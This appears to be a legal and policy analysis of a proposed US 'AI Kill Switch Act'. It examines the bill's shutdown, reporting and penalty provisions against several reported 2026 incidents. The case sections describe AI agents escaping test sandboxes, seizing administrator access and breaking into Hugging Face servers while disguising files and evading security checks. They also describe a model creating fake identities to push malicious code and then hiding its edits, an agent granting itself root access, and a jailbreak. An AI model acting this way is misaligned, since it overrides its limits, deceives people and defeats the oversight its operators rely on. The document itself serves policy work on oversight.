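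The order was also broad for a response to one jailbreak. It took Mythos away from vetted organizations, including some that run critical infrastructure, that were using it to find and fix vulnerabilities. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from a model they might have helped repair. Other companies' models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That explains why officials watched Anthropic more closely, but not why they reacted so strongly to a bypass that unlocked abilities other models already had. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon added to suspicions that the government had singled it out.

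The order also affected other developers. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary program. One person familiar with the episode called the result "a de-facto licensing regime." That seems accurate, since a company that declines to volunteer can expect a letter like the one Anthropic received.

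In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts." An export rule would be a poor basis for that process, even with better procedures, because it depends on who is using a model rather than what the model can do. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality that Friday, all American users, including criminals, could have kept using a model that officials considered too dangerous to leave online.

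## What the AI Kill Switch Act says

Lieu and Moran's bill would replace the borrowed export rule with a procedure written for AI systems. It would add one section, 2220F, to the Homeland Security Act. The draft is 15 pages long, and the meaning of much of the early text depends on definitions at the end.

### What prompted the bill

The U.S. Congress draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, 2026, before Hugging Face or OpenAI disclosed the attack, so neither disclosure can have prompted it. The agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face came about three hours before the time stamp. Even if Lieu's office had heard of the attack that day, the drafting had almost certainly begun earlier. The file also contains the date June 25, which may be when someone created it, and its document number ends in 13, which is probably a version number.

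Press reports confused this sequence in opposite ways. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a BBC story reproduced by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's admission. The admission may explain when the bill was launched, but it can't explain the bill's contents. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) puts the introduction before the break-in in its headline, although the article gives the right dates.

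The June export order against Anthropic most likely prompted the bill. Lieu had signed the June 18 letter that questioned Lutnick about the order. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) says the members worried about the precedent and asked whether other companies' models might be next. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the government had given no official explanation. The members asked for a reply by June 26, the day after the earlier date in the bill's file.

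Lieu drew the connection himself in an August article, complaining that the government had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world." He wrote that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the order as part of an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight" that month, which also affected OpenAI. Politico reported that Lieu cited the restrictions on both companies at the launch.

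The export order explains the bill's procedure better than it explains the list of events that would trigger that procedure. Lutnick acted because people might misuse a model, but most of the listed events involve a model's own behavior, such as hiding from a monitor or obtaining its own weights. Researchers had seen similar behavior before July. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wrote in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

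The reporting duty may have come from Moran. Politico notes that he introduced a bill on incident reporting in June. This is apparently the bill in LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which lists a single Republican sponsor and an introduction date of June 25. The earlier date in Lieu's file is also June 25, but this could be a coincidence. The July 13 draft names only Lieu, so Moran may have joined late.

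The text seems to have changed little, if at all, between July 13 and its introduction ten days later. The official U.S. Congress record gives the same statement of purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which links to the introduced version, reports the same thresholds, penalties and reporting deadline. A bill tracker's summary gives the same time limits for appeals. The sponsors evidently did not rewrite the bill to address the break-in, because the introduced version still excludes incidents during structured testing.

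### Which companies and systems it covers

The bill binds a "covered entity". A company is one only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

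A developer that keeps its models entirely to itself does not meet the second condition. The first condition is broad enough to include a software company that builds a product on a model it rents from someone else. If the product earns enough, the Act also binds that company, even though it may be able to switch off only its product, not the underlying model.

The third condition counts only revenue from the technology, so a large retailer with a small AI business would not qualify on its total sales. But the wording is unclear about whether a company adds up the revenue from all its covered systems or counts each one separately. Broadband Breakfast reads it as a test for each system. On that reading, a model released in June would be outside the bill until the following January, however many people used it, because it would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year. A company that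 replaced its models every year might never be bound. Adding up the revenue would avoid this result and is probably what the sponsors intended.

A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US price of cloud computing. The Secretary determines that price. The developer's own costs don't matter, so a company can't get under the threshold by owning its chips or buying cheap electricity. The amount of computing that $100 million buys changes with the market. If renting one AI chip costs $2 an hour, it buys 50 million chip-hours. If the price falls to $1, a developer can use 100 million chip-hours before the bill applies, and its model may be considerably more powerful.

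Broadband Breakfast describes this as the cost of training the system, but the Act refers to the computing power used to develop it, which could also include experiments and failed runs. The Act does not explain how to treat a new model built from an older one. A cheap update to an expensive model is covered if the older model's computing counts. Otherwise, the update might not be covered, even though it is more capable.

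The definition of an AI system includes software and hardware that use AI to operate autonomously, so it covers an agent as a whole and not only the model inside it.

### What the Secretary could change each year

The $500 million and $100 million figures are starting points. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule. Ninety days is very little time for a federal rule, since an agency normally publishes a proposal and considers public comments before it decides.

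The Secretary would have to weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance capabilities relevant to national security, and what the systems can do. Hardly any company with $500 million in AI revenue is a small business, so the first factor suggests the drafters expected a Secretary might lower the threshold. The text also does not stop a Secretary from raising it so high that very few companies qualify.

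Ted Lieu told CNBC, in an interview his office reproduced, that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he left room for including them later.

Under the draft, the Secretary could decide by rule which companies and models the bill covers, but could not change Congress's definition of a covered incident, which determines when the government may issue an emergency order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) overstates this rulemaking power by reporting that CISA would also decide which security incidents the bill covers.

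The Secretary also could not remove the exemption for non-commercial use. The Act does not cover an entity that operates a covered technology, or offers it to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only." At the present threshold this exempts almost nobody, because an entity with no commercial use is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue from the technology. The exemption would matter more if a Secretary lowered the threshold far enough to reach universities. A commercial company does not qualify for the exemption just by giving some users free access.

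### Four things a company must be able to do

CISA would have 90 days to issue a second rule, which it would also have to renew every year. This one would require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference of its covered technology;
- terminate users' access to it;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
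- shut the technology down.

Terminating users' access closes the product to customers, but the company can still run the model internally. Stopping inference ends that internal use as well. The draft does not define "shut down" or explain what it adds to stopping inference. Shutting down might also mean ending training, or taking the weights off the machines that run them.

The third ability has the narrowest effect but the widest grounds, which include the risk of a covered incident and the risk of a breach of the law or the company's own terms of service. A company would therefore need to be able to cut off one suspicious customer without disrupting service for the others, which the June export order had made impossible for Anthropic.

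The rule would require companies to have these abilities, but a company that found its model behaving dangerously would have no duty under the bill to use them until the Secretary ordered it to. The bill also does not require tests or government approval before a model is released. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu told CNBC.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that developers would have to ensure their systems can be "immediately powered off". The draft sets no time limit for shutdown, though CISA could set one in its rule. Without one, a mechanism that took days to reach every copy of a model might satisfy the bill.

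The sponsors' announcement describes the duty as the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The campaign site 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* also lists slowing a system down among the abilities companies would need. But throttling, which means making a model run slower or limiting how much people can use it, is not one of the four. It appears in a separate list of graduated measures that the Secretary must only consider requiring:

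- throttling the rate of inference, users' access or the computing power assigned to the system;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary would have to consider matching these measures to how severe and immediate the risk is, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The last measure is the most useful for avoiding such disruption, since a hospital or power company that relied on a model could keep working on an older one. But after considering the whole list, the Secretary could lawfully leave everything except shutdown, which is already compulsory, out of the rule. The graduated response that Lieu presents as the bill's design would then depend on what companies had chosen to build.

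Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. If it met each deadline on the last day, companies would get these standards three months after the binding rule.

### Fifteen days to report an incident

The same rule would require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The sponsors describe the purpose as learning from failures, and 15 days is adequate for that. It is slow for telling the Secretary when to issue an emergency order, since the agents at Hugging Face went from their first command to administrative control in under 13 hours.

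The bill allows an order whenever the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, even if the report has not arrived. The information could come from a victim or the press. The bill would also let CISA subpoena documents and sworn testimony, and investigate abroad where other law permits, but those powers help only if someone at the agency already suspects an incident.

The draft does not specify what a report must contain. Nonpublic information that a company submits would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets people request government records, and from equivalent state, local and tribal laws. This exemption probably makes companies more willing to describe their failures candidly, but it could also keep the public and other developers from ever hearing of an incident that did not lead to an order.

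### The four kinds of covered incident

An emergency order requires a covered incident. The draft lists four kinds, and each counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The draft defines it as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods, but it does not define "other structured testing." Much of the argument about whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in depends on that phrase.

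| Kind of incident | Must serious harm have occurred? | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered technology | No | Whether a person who interferes also counts |
| Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | Whose intention matters when developer and operator disagree |
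| Concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | How anyone would establish an AI's intention |
| A loss-of-control scenario | No | What counts as the technology's goal |

Deaths and damage therefore matter only for the second kind. For the other three, the Secretary could act before anyone had been hurt. An order would be most useful when a model has started to resist shutdown, and it would make little sense to wait for ten deaths.

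The drawback is that the other three kinds have no lower limit. An agent that hid a failed software test from an automatic monitor while working for a paying customer would, on a literal reading, have concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. The company would have to report it, and the Secretary could issue an order. The order would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown would be hard to justify. But models misbehave in small ways often enough that CISA could receive a great many such reports and have trouble finding the serious ones.

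The fourth kind has the broadest definition. In a loss-of-control scenario, a covered technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft gives four examples:

- The technology behaves contrary to instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise high-stakes.
- It alters operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
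- It gains access to its own weights without authorization.

The draft introduces these examples with "including", which American courts usually read to mean that a list is incomplete, so a court could accept other unintended goals too. Virtualization & Cloud Review lists unauthorized access to "sensitive resources" among the bill's concerns, but the only unauthorized access the draft names is to the system's own weights. Breaking into another company's servers would have to qualify under the general definition or one of the other examples.

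In the Reuters report *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) paraphrases loss of control as the model carrying out a risky action that the developer did not intend. The draft refers to a goal rather than an action, and its general definition does not require any risk. The distinction between an action and a goal matters in Lieu's favorite example. In his August article, he imagines sending his son to buy milk with too little money. The boy comes home without milk, but an AI agent might rob a bank to get the rest of the money. The robbery is unintended, but the agent's goal, buying the milk, is the one it was given. This is clearly a loss of control under Rozen's paraphrase, but arguable under the draft. A lawyer for the Secretary would do better to say that getting money by any means had become a goal in itself, or to rely on the draft's example about high-stakes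 settings.

As written, the clause could miss some of the behavior that most worries Lieu while covering trivial cases where a model departs from its task. If the sponsors want it to cover harmful means as well as unintended goals, they could add a few words.

### From a determination to an audit

Companies would have to build a shutdown mechanism and report incidents only after CISA had issued a rule. The Secretary's power to issue an emergency order does not depend on CISA's rules and would apparently be available as soon as the bill became law. In the first months, the Secretary might therefore order a company to use a mechanism it had not yet been required to build.

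An order would proceed in these steps:

1. The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This can include any of the four required actions.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and its telemetry, the records a system sends out about its own operation.
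4. The company notifies operators and users of the order, as far as it can, and tells them how it might affect them.
5. The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
6. CISA checks this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review.

The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the company and each action ordered. The report has no deadline.

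The Secretary has to consult the other two officials but does not need their agreement. The draft does not set a standard of proof for the determination or require the Secretary to give the company reasons. The report to Congress would include information about the determination, but the company would not necessarily see it.

Politico writes that the government could act against models it "deems too dangerous", and the sponsors' announcement refers to systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The draft, however, requires an incident to have already occurred. It is also broader on severity, because it does not use the word "catastrophic". It uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on graduated measures, to describe when a company's own framework might apply.

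Lieu describes shutdown as a last resort, to be used "only when nothing less will do," but the draft sets a weaker condition, that a shutdown be proportionate. A last-resort rule would require the Secretary to show that slowing the system or cutting off certain users would not have worked, while under a proportionality rule it may be enough to show that a shutdown was a reasonable response to a serious incident. The Secretary could presumably order milder measures such as slowing the system, since the draft does not limit orders to the four required actions. But a company that had never built a way to slow its model might be unable to comply.

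Preserving the weights makes an order reversible, lets investigators study the model that misbehaved, and prevents a company from destroying evidence. The sponsors' announcement lists preserving forensic records as a general feature of the bill, alongside incident reporting, but the duty applies only after an order. A company that reported an incident and received no order could delete the model unless another law prohibited it.

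### Appeals and the end of an order

A company that objects has 48 hours from the order to petition the Secretary, who issued it, for reconsideration. The order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no response by then, the petition is considered refused.

The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. It has 60 days from the date of the order, even if it petitions the Secretary first. If the company took the full 48 hours to petition and the Secretary took the full five days to answer, 53 days would remain. The draft does not require a company to petition the Secretary before going to court, and it does not address whether the court can suspend an order while it considers the case. Federal appeals courts generally can, but they do not have to, and judges may hesitate to let a system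 restart when the government has just called it out of control.

This is considerably more than Anthropic had in June, when the government offered no appeal. Customers would get notice of an order where practicable, but only the company could petition or seek review under the bill. A business like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Anthropic's models, would therefore need another legal basis for a case.

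The draft also has no procedure for ending an order, no expiry date and no periodic review. A company that spent three months repairing its model would have missed both deadlines for challenging the order, and the bill gives it no right to ask for release because the danger has passed. It could argue that an order still in force after the incident is over is no longer proportionate, but the Secretary would decide when to respond. The lack of criteria for ending an order is surprising, because Lieu himself had pressed Lutnick for such criteria in June.

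### Penalties and the 30-day cure

A company that violates the section could owe up to $2 million for each day of the violation, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the part on emergency orders. The higher rate applies to that whole part, so a company that shut its model down but failed to preserve the weights or notify its users could also face it. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the maximum as $20 million "per violation". If a company defied an order for a month, that would be about a thirtieth of the penalty the draft allows.

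Suppose a company has $500 million in annual revenue from its model, the minimum for the bill to apply. If it defies an order for 25 days, the maximum penalty, at $20 million a day, equals the model's revenue for the previous year. At the lower maximum rate of $2 million a day, which applies to violations such as failing to maintain a shutdown mechanism, the penalty would take 250 days to reach that amount.

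The penalty is a much smaller burden for a larger company. One with $10 billion a year in AI revenue takes in about $27 million a day, more than the maximum daily penalty for defiance. If the order stopped its main product, paying the penalty could cost less than obeying.

These are maximums, and the Secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing any penalty. The amount would depend on factors such as how serious the violation was, how much the company was at fault, its record, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily.

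Because of the hearing, a penalty would come too late to stop a model during an emergency. To stop one quickly, the Secretary could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal district court for "appropriate relief", which would normally include an injunction (a court order to comply). The Secretary can also refer a violation that is "about to occur". For the largest companies, an injunction is probably a stronger threat than a penalty, since a company that ignores one can be held in contempt of court. The bill contains no criminal penalties, although Lutnick had warned Anthropic of criminal penalties under export law.

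One clause could weaken all of this. A minor violation, or a "technical defect" that causes a violation, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report or a gap in the paperwork, but a shutdown mechanism that does not work is also a technical defect, and the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. On a literal reading, a company could discover during an emergency that it could not stop its model, repair the mechanism four weeks later and owe no penalty.

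## Whether the bill would have applied to these cases

In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents," meaning the Hugging Face break-in and the events behind the June export order. Under the July 13 draft, though, the Secretary of Homeland Security probably could not have issued an emergency order in either case. The break-in happened during a test, and the bill excludes incidents during testing. In June the government was worried about what Anthropic's models might do, but the bill allows an order only after an incident has happened.

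Two news outlets noticed the testing problem within days. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* (2026) answers the question of whether the break-in would trigger the bill with "Probably not under the bill's current language." TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) concludes that the break-in "may not itself qualify." Neither article addresses whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had left their test environment. The bill is not law and no court has interpreted it, so any answer is an inference from the wording.

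### Whether the bill covers OpenAI's unreleased model

The draft from the U.S. Congress covers companies that offer systems to third parties, but a system itself only has to pass the $100 million computing threshold. If GPT-5.6 Sol passes it, the similarly sized research prototype probably does too. Broadband Breakfast instead describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, and notes that OpenAI had not released the model in the breach.

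It is less clear whether selling other models would make OpenAI answerable for the prototype. The draft requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity." This suggests that a company that comes under the bill through its products has duties for every expensive system it runs. But the definition of a covered entity repeats the words "such technology", which could mean that the operation, sales and revenue must all involve the same system. Cutting off users also makes no sense for a model without customers. The broader reading still seems better, because stopping inference does make sense for an internal model. If a court disagreed, the government could still rely on Sol, which OpenAI sells and which ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines.

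The revenue test is harder to meet if the $500 million has to come from a single model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 the same month. On that reading, the bill would never have covered the prototype, and it would not have covered these three models in July 2026 because they had earned nothing in 2025.

The government could answer in two ways. It could argue that "such technology" means all of a company's covered systems together, because singular words in federal statutes normally include the plural. Or it could treat ChatGPT as the system, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously, and ChatGPT had plenty of revenue in 2025. The second argument is awkward because ChatGPT did not attack anyone, so it would be simpler to add up the revenue from all the covered systems.

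The Secretary could remove both doubts in the yearly rule on which companies and systems the bill covers. The rule could count all AI revenue together and include unreleased models run by a company that sells other models. Dropping the third-party condition would be riskier, since a company could argue that updating a definition does not include deleting part of it. No rule could change the testing exclusion, because it is part of the definition of a covered incident.

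### Which trigger the break-in fits

The break-in killed nobody, neither company has reported economic damage near $100 million, and there is no evidence that the agents resisted an instruction to shut down. The remaining grounds for applying the bill are concealment and loss of control.

On concealment, OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own records, including by injecting malicious code into the evaluator's container. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, so OpenAI could argue that the models concealed nothing. It could also argue that a program that grades answers is not a monitoring mechanism. The evidence of concealment at Hugging Face is stronger, because agents there gave malicious files harmless-sounding labels and reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. The draft does not require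 the monitor to belong to the developer, so Hugging Face's own security tools should count.

To show loss of control, the Secretary could point out that the agents ignored instructions and created administrator accounts for themselves. OpenAI would reply that they were pursuing the goal it had set, which was to pass the test. But the outside reviewers found that most of the agents they sampled were mainly trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, which weakens that reply. Either trigger would probably be enough if the testing exclusion did not apply.

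### Whether the exclusion ended when the agents got out

The exclusion covers "red-teaming or other structured testing." ExploitGym is a set of 898 scored tasks, which is "other structured testing" on any ordinary reading, so OpenAI would hardly need to show that it is also red-teaming. The test fits the draft's definition of red-teaming only partly, because the model attacks other software instead of being attacked itself. OpenAI could still argue that the test measures the risk of misuse, which the definition mentions.

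The government's case is that the agents' conduct stopped being part of the test once they went outside it. OpenAI was testing whether models could attack the programs it had given them, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of that test. The agents wrote that they had no permission to attack anything else. The exclusion presumably exists so that a company can find out whether a model hides its abilities or resists shutdown without having to report each result, and excluding damage to outsiders would not serve that purpose.

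The exclusion also applies to all four kinds of incident, including the one based on deaths. If the exclusion lasted as long as the test ran, a model could escape from a test and kill ten people without causing a covered incident. Courts try to avoid readings with such absurd results.

OpenAI would have a good answer from the text. The words "controlled environment" appear only in the definition of red-teaming. "Other structured testing" must cover testing that does not meet that definition, or the phrase would add nothing. So when the agents left the controlled environment, the red-teaming may have ended, but the structured testing continued, because the tests were still running and the agents still had their assigned tasks. OpenAI could also quote the sponsors' announcement, which refers to future incidents involving a "deployed" model.

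The government could respond that a general phrase usually takes its meaning from the specific one beside it, so "other structured testing" should also mean testing under control. That argument is reasonable and the bill's purpose supports the government, but on the whole the wording favors OpenAI. A Secretary could issue and defend an order, but could not count on winning.

### Incidents during training

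The exclusion does not mention training, and some of OpenAI's earlier incidents happened during training runs. One agent left the first request for a missing file in the package store in May, and another reached an outside chatbot on September 20. Neither did anything as serious as the break-in, but OpenAI would find it harder to argue that these runs were tests.

OpenAI's technical report describes a minor example. During training, an agent had to make a post on a locally hosted social media site show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. It overwrote a system file that governs who has administrator rights, gave itself root access and changed the time, and it received a positive score for this. Under a literal reading of the draft, this was a loss of control, because one of the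 draft's examples is altering safety restrictions without authorization.

The bill might therefore cover an agent that changed the time on a practice post, but not the agents that took over parts of another company's network. OpenAI could argue that reinforcement learning is also structured testing, because each attempt gets a score. But by that reasoning, nearly everything a developer does with a model before release would count as testing.

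### When OpenAI would have had to report

The testing exclusion affects reporting as well as orders, because a company has to report only covered incidents. If the exclusion applied to the break-in, OpenAI would not have had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI did report the events to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

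If the exclusion did not apply and the reporting rule was already in force, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI became "aware of a covered incident":

| What OpenAI learned | Date | Report due 15 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were using the package store as a message board and a route to other systems | June 27 | July 12 |
| Agents had taken administrator control of the package store | July 5 | July 20 |
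| Agents were misusing credentials inside OpenAI | July 19 | August 3 |
| Its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | July 20 | August 4 |

OpenAI could not have been aware of the break-in on July 5, because it had not happened yet. A July 20 deadline makes sense only if the takeover of the package store was itself a covered incident. The agents had left their sandboxes by then but were still inside OpenAI's research network, so the answer depends on whether the "controlled environment" included that network. Nobody connected the July 19 alert with Hugging Face until July 20, so August 4 is the best deadline for the break-in itself, although the Department could argue for August 3, counting from the alert.

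OpenAI told the public on July 21, two weeks before either August deadline. Even if the reporting period had started on June 27, OpenAI could have waited to report until the day after its agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. The reporting rule would have produced a record for the government but would not have forced OpenAI to give a warning in time.

The draft ties the reporting deadline to when a company becomes aware of an incident. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) instead describes a duty to report within 15 days of using one of its shutdown capabilities. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had to report by August 3, whether or not the exclusion applied, because it began stopping tests on July 19. But a company would also have to report every time it suspended a customer for breaking its terms of service.

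An emergency order would have had a similar timing problem. While the agents were inside Hugging Face, nobody knew whose they were, so the Secretary would have had no company to send an order to. By July 20 OpenAI was already stopping the tests. An order that day could still have helped, because it would have required government inspectors to check the shutdown, and OpenAI did not find the last running version until July 29.

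### The June export order and the missing incident

An emergency order requires an incident that "has occurred". In June the government feared what foreign intelligence services might do with a jailbreak like the one Amazon had found in Fable 5, but it did not identify any attack that had used one.

The government's best argument would be that the jailbreak was itself a loss of control, because Anthropic did not intend Fable to write attack code for people who got around its safeguards. But the model was doing what its user asked, so "loss of control" would be an odd description. This reading would also make every successful jailbreak of a covered model an incident.

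The testing exclusion would be another obstacle. Amazon's researchers were using adversarial methods to find flaws in an AI system, which is close to the bill's definition of red-teaming. The exclusion fits their work better than it fits the break-in at Hugging Face. Amazon had been testing Fable, so the government did not have even a jailbreak to cite for Mythos 5.

Some supporters describe a broader power than the draft contains. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm." Yona (2026) writes in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* that any threat to national security would qualify. Either power would have covered the June case if the government was right about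 the danger, but the draft contains neither. The draft treats national security only as a factor in deciding which companies to cover, and "credible risk" appears in the passage on graduated measures.

Under that passage, the Secretary would have to consider requiring controls that could be used when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident." The June worry could meet that test. If attackers used a jailbroken model to cause $100 million in damage, that would count as a covered incident because the developer did not intend the use, so a serious jailbreak is evidence of a risk of one. Such a rule might have required Anthropic to build a way to switch off Fable's hacking abilities while leaving the rest of the model running.

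But the rule could only require Anthropic to have such a control. Anthropic would still have decided whether to use it before an incident occurred. The same is true of the required ability to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as a risk. That ability also would not have helped in June, because Anthropic could not tell which accounts to suspend.

The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so Lutnick could still have sent the same letter. The bill's procedure would not have been available for the emergency its sponsors cite, though they can fairly say it is better than the one he used.

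### The UK test against a real software project

A third case tests the exclusion differently, because the agents did not escape from anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

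In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

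The argument about escape is harder to make here because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. The models also ran without their filters against hacking requests. If the exclusion ends when a model leaves its controlled environment, it never ended here, because the agents used access they had permission to use. The better argument for the Secretary is that pressuring a stranger on GitHub was not part of the test, wherever the model was running. A lawyer for the Secretary could also argue that an environment connected to the whole internet was never controlled, but this would show only that the work was not red-teaming. A series of 122 planned runs is still structured testing.

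The triggers also fit this case less well than the Hugging Face case. Mythos 5 hid its actions from human reviewers, but the draft refers to concealment from a "mechanism", which may not include people. Using Tor to get around GitHub's network restrictions comes closer to the draft's wording, if those restrictions count as monitoring. To find a loss of control, the Secretary would have to identify an unintended goal. AISI had set the goal of solving the challenge and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, so the problem was their method rather than their goal.

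Any order would have had to go to Anthropic, since AISI is not a company with AI revenue. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to others, though only by invitation, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes. Invitation-only access would be enough, because the draft does not require a public release. But the model was less than two months old, so the revenue problem arises again.

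Anthropic's own cases are even harder to fit into the bill. In four tests, Anthropic reports, Claude models gained access to real systems after someone mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The environment was not under control, so the tests may not have been red-teaming either. But a model that attacks a real target because its operator told it the target is simulated is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own.

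LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May. Several of the most serious known incidents therefore happened in the one setting that the bill excludes. Such incidents happen in testing because developers switch off safeguards to measure the most a model can do. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from people misusing public models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory incident reporting and "greater visibility into internal deployments." The bill would provide little of that if courts read the exclusion broadly.

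### Whether the concealment trigger is too broad

Outside testing, the bill is too broad, because even trivial concealment counts. If OpenAI's long-running model disguised its access token during ordinary internal work rather than a test, the bill would probably have covered the incident, even though the model had been open with its user.

Companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to an Axios report cited by LawAI. Many of these probably occurred in testing, and many may involve no concealment. But if there were 20,000 incidents and only one in a hundred met the definition, companies would have to file 200 reports.

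The trigger may also miss the cases that matter most, because it will catch clumsy concealment much more often than skillful concealment. Yona asks how anyone would know if AI systems became really good at concealing their capabilities. In the UK case, AISI caught Mythos 5 because the model set off an alarm while trying to disguise its traffic. If the model had hidden its traffic well, there would have been no alarm and nothing to report.

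The definition should still be broad for reporting, because small, clumsy attempts are the best warning anyone will probably get before a model learns to hide them well, and a report places little burden on a company. An emergency order could interrupt a service that many people use, but the draft uses the same definition for both. Congress could keep the low threshold for reports and set a higher one for orders, instead of relying on the Secretary to respond proportionately.

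### Likely results and changes to the wording

| Case | Possible trigger | Exclusion or other obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Concealment or loss of control | Structured testing, though the agents had left the sandbox | Doubtful, with the wording in OpenAI's favor |
| OpenAI's training incidents | Loss of control | The exclusion does not mention training | Probably covered, if all of OpenAI's AI revenue counts |
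| June export order | None | No incident had occurred, and Amazon was testing the model | No emergency order |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | Concealment, weakly | Structured testing throughout | Probably no emergency order |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | None that clearly fits | Structured testing, though not in a controlled environment | Probably no emergency order |

Congress could settle most of these doubts with a few words:

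- **Testing:** End the exclusion when a system affects a person or computer that is not part of the test. This would remove the exclusion as an obstacle in the Hugging Face, UK and Anthropic cases. Requiring all excluded testing to take place in a controlled environment would help with Hugging Face but leave the UK test in doubt.
- **Training:** State whether the exclusion includes it.
- **Unreleased models:** Apply the bill to every covered technology that a covered company operates, whether or not the company sells it.
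- **Revenue:** Count the revenue from all of a company's covered technologies together, so that new models do not escape for their first year.
- **Loss of control:** Refer to an unintended "goal or method". The UK case would then fit much better.
- **Concealment:** Allow an emergency order only if the concealment could stop people from detecting or preventing serious harm.
- **Risk:** Let the Secretary issue an order when there is a credible risk of a covered incident, as well as after one.

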